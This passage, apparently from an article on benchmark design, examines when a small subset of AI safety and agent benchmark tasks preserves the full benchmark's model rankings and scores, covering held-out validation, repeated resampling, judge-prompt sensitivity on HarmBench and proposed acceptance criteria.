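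Scores in the 24 rows also range widely, from 19.1 to 82.2 out of 100. At default settings, the three leading models scored 76.6, 76.5 and 74.5, each with a margin of 3.5 points. Their order is uncertain even on all 240 tasks, and the held-out error of 3.4 points is larger than the gaps between them.

The subset is probably weakest on unsafe pressure and misconduct, the two dimensions closest to safety. At least 95% of the rows passed 26 of the tasks on these dimensions, so five tasks from either one will often leave the best models tied.

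### A perfect ranking with the wrong scores

Some validations use far fewer models. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, chose subsets of four benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They held out each agent in turn, chose tasks using the other agents, and estimated the held-out agent's score from those tasks. They then took the smallest subset for which the Spearman correlation was at least 0.95 at that size and also with one task fewer and one task more.

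The required size varied greatly. They kept 50 of 295 tasks in OSWorld but 52 of 63 in OSWorld2, so a builder can't assume that a tenth or a sixth of the tasks will be enough. These are the held-out results around the chosen size for two of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks in subset | Spearman | Average score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (nine agents) | 49 | 0.967 | 4.4 points |
| | 50 | 0.983 | 2.2 points |
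| | 51 | 1.000 | 4.2 points |
| CUA-World (seven agents) | 25 | 0.964 | 7.4 points |
| | 26 | 1.000 | 5.1 points |
| | 27 | 1.000 | 2.1 points |

A subset of 26 CUA-World tasks ranked the models in the same order as the full set, but its scores were off by an average of 5.1 points. Such a subset could be good enough for ranking but unsuitable for estimating a rate.

The OSWorld results show that the error at a single subset size can be misleading. At 50 tasks, the chosen subset had an error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for random subsets stratified by difficulty. At 49 and 51 tasks, its error was 4.4 and 4.2 points, about the same as for random selection, so the advantage at 50 looks like luck. At 32 tasks, the chosen subset had a smaller advantage, with an error of 4.5 points compared with 5.1 for stratified random selection.

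How much reordering the 0.95 limit allows also depends on the number of agents. With seven agents, one pair of adjacent agents can swap places, and with nine, three pairs can. Aggarwal and colleagues sensibly checked neighbouring subset sizes to avoid a lucky result, but this can't make up for having so few agents. They also reselected the final tasks using every agent, so only later agents can test the published subsets.

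### Repeating the choice 200 times

A single successful subset is weak evidence for a selection method. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, give a protocol for measuring how much the result varies. Their methods choose whole datasets from a large collection, not individual prompts, but the same steps apply to both:

1. Remove a random 20% of the datasets.
2. Choose a subset of a given size from the remaining 80%.
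3. Compare the models' ranking on the subset with their ranking on the whole collection.
4. Repeat 200 times, then report the average and the middle 95% of the results.

A second version of the protocol removes 20% of the models instead. Removing them had little effect on the average agreement and mainly widened the range of results.

Gusev and Zaytsev call the repetition a bootstrap, although they sample without replacement. The table gives the number of datasets needed for a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Each figure is the median across the selection methods that reached it:

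| Collection | Average reaches 0.90 | Lower end of the 95% range reaches 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Time series (112 datasets, 35 models) | 5 | 11 |
| Text tasks (57 datasets, 31 models) | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems (30 datasets, 9 models) | 15 | Not within 20 |

A builder using only the averages would choose a subset about half as large as the stricter test requires. The lower end is a better guide because the builder will use one subset, not the average of 200.

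The comparison with random selection gave mixed results. Averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, the best method's Spearman correlation was about 0.95 for time series, against 0.92 for random selection, and 0.96 against 0.93 for text tasks. For recommender systems, random selection had the highest correlation of all the methods, at 0.83.

Gusev and Zaytsev suggest that selection works when the features describing the datasets reflect what makes models perform differently. In their tests on artificial data, their method clearly beat random selection when the features were informative, but lost most of that advantage when the features were mostly noise. This is a reason to doubt methods that pick safety benchmark prompts only for variety in wording or topic, unless that variety also separates the models.

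The advantages for time series and text are statistically significant, with reported p-values below 10⁻²⁶. These p-values overstate the evidence because their calculation assumes the 200 trials are independent, when the trials share most of their datasets. The comparison also uses the best set of features for each method, which gives each method several chances to beat random selection. The gains may be real but somewhat smaller on new collections.

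The builder of the invented benchmark can adapt the protocol by removing a random fifth of the templates in each trial, so that all clones of a template are removed or kept together. Each cell draws on ten templates, so enough prompts would nearly always remain to fill every cell.

### Uncertainty in the full ranking

All these tests treat the ranking on the full benchmark as correct, but that ranking has errors too. When the same 24 rows were ranked separately on Wu and colleagues' 160 public tasks and 80 private tasks, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.88, no higher than that between the random 40-task subsets and the full set.

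The judge is another source of error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response with each of 12 prompts. The prompts shared the same definition of harm but varied in whether the judge assessed each claim separately, whether it had an expert persona, and how the instructions were worded.

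The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge prompt. The model rankings were more stable. The Kendall correlation between two judge prompts averaged 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), so two prompts disagreed on the order of slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models on average.

The disagreements were mostly among models with similar rates. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the 12 judge prompts put a pair in opposite orders. The last column compares the models' published rates under each prompt:

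| Pair | Resamples with a reversal | Prompts that rate the first model less safe |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 9 of 12, with one tie |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% | 11 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 | 55.8% | 11 of 12, with one tie |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% | 11 of 12, with one tie |

The reversal rates overstate how unstable the rankings are, because a comparison counts as reversed if the order changes under just one of the 12 judge prompts. They still show that a benchmark builder shouldn't rely on one judge prompt to rank models this close. The paper calls MiniMax M2's position as the safest model stable, but the 51.5% figure for its comparison with GPT-4.1 doesn't support that.

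When Zhang used three judge models, the average correlation fell to 0.74. The judge models had different prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. The study also didn't compare the labels with human ones, so we don't know which judge prompt gives the most accurate ranking. Each tested model gave only one response per request, so the results leave out variation between responses to the same request.

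Comparing the subset with the full set won't reveal judge errors, because both use the same responses and labels. If the judge wrongly favours one model, a subset that preserves the ranking perfectly will reproduce the mistake and still show a correlation of 1. The builder should therefore judge the full set again with at least one other judge prompt and, if possible, another judge model. If two models change order when rejudged, their ranking is unresolved, and that pair should not count for or against the subset.

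### Criteria for accepting a subset

There is no accepted standard for when a subset is good enough. The criteria in this table are an editorial judgement, not a result from any of the studies. They apply to models that had no part in choosing the subset:

| Use | When to accept the subset |
|---|---|
| Screening | It catches every model whose rate on the full set is at least 10 points above the limit, and its score error is no larger than that of a typical random subset with the same quotas |
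| Public ranking | The lower end of the interval for Kendall is at least 0.90, including on later releases, and the subset reverses no pair that the full set clearly separates |
| Release decision | It can justify stopping a release, but approval requires the full set |

Screening can tolerate ranking errors because it is used to decide which models need the full benchmark. A developer can then run all 720 prompts on any version near the limit.

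A public ranking needs the stricter test because readers will compare neighbouring models. It should group models that neither the subset nor the full set can separate. If the subset fails on later releases, the ranking should go back to the full set until the builder has chosen and tested a new subset.

A model's rank hardly matters for a release decision, since the safest of eight models can still be too dangerous to release. The developer needs a failure rate for each attack family, with a margin of error. If a model responds safely to all 12 encoded prompts in the subset, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate for such prompts is still 22%. Safe responses to all 120 in the full set lower that limit to 2.5% if the prompts are independent, or to about 4.4% if they give only as much information as 67 independent prompts.
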